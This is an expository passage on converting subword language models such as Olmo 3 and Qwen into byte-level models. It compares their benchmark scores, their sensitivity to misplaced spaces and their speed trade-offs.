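Training a competitive byte-level model from scratch takes a lot of compute. *Byte Language Models* (2026) found that byte-level models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of compute. Some developers therefore convert a finished subword model into a byte-level one.

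In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, into a byte-level model using less than 1% of the text such a model normally needs. The table compares it with three other byte-level models with public weights, on tasks including CUTE, the benchmark of word and letter manipulation.

| Model | CUTE (%) | Code (%) | Maths (%) | Science, multiple choice (%) |
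|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolmo 7B | 78.6 | 40.7 | 48.9 | 65.5 |
| EvaByte 6.5B | 50.8 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 54.0 |
| TFree-Hat 7B | 54.2 | 36.9 | 35.8 | 62.1 |
| BLT 7B | 52.3 | 31.6 | 15.7 | 49.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B (subword) | 56.9 | 39.5 | 55.3 | 66.3 |

Bolmo's high score on CUTE is partly due to the 75 million tokens of similar exercises in its training data. The score is also little evidence of how well Bolmo handles changes in spacing, because CUTE's exercises are about letters in clean text.

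Bolmo's design probably leaves it sensitive to spaces. Minixhofer and colleagues trained it to place its patch boundaries where Olmo's subword tokeniser would, and it does so with over 99% accuracy. A stray space that splits a token in Olmo will therefore probably split the patch in Bolmo. Bolmo also adds a subword vector to each byte, taken from the longest vocabulary entry that ends at that byte. With the toy vocabulary, the final "t" would get the vector for ␣cat in "the cat" and the one for ␣at in "the c at". This may be one reason Bolmo 1B did so badly on noisy English in *TokSuite*.

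Byte-level models without patches avoid these problems. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) found that they perform best at character-level understanding but take more compute to train and run. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) showed that the approach can work for a large model. They cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, kept the layers between the input and output vocabularies, and continued training for about 1,430 GPU-hours, not counting training data generation.

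With its thinking mode off, the converted model scored 84.0% on CUTE, up from 75.2%. Its results on competition maths, programming and a broad exam were within the margin of error of the original's, but it scored 4.7 points lower on Chinese exam questions and 5.7 points lower on following instructions.

The main drawback is speed. The byte-level version takes as long for each byte as the original takes for each token, so it writes Chinese at about a quarter of the speed and takes 6.5 times as long to read a 64-kilobyte prompt. Bolmo's patches make it faster, but it overtakes Olmo only when the patches average about 6.6 bytes, compared with about 4.4 for Olmo's tokens.

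Zhang and colleagues did not test misplaced spaces. Giving the original and converted models the same misspaced questions would be a good test of whether reading bytes helps, since both have the same architecture apart from the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues have not released the converted model, but anyone can run this comparison on Bolmo 7B and Olmo 3.
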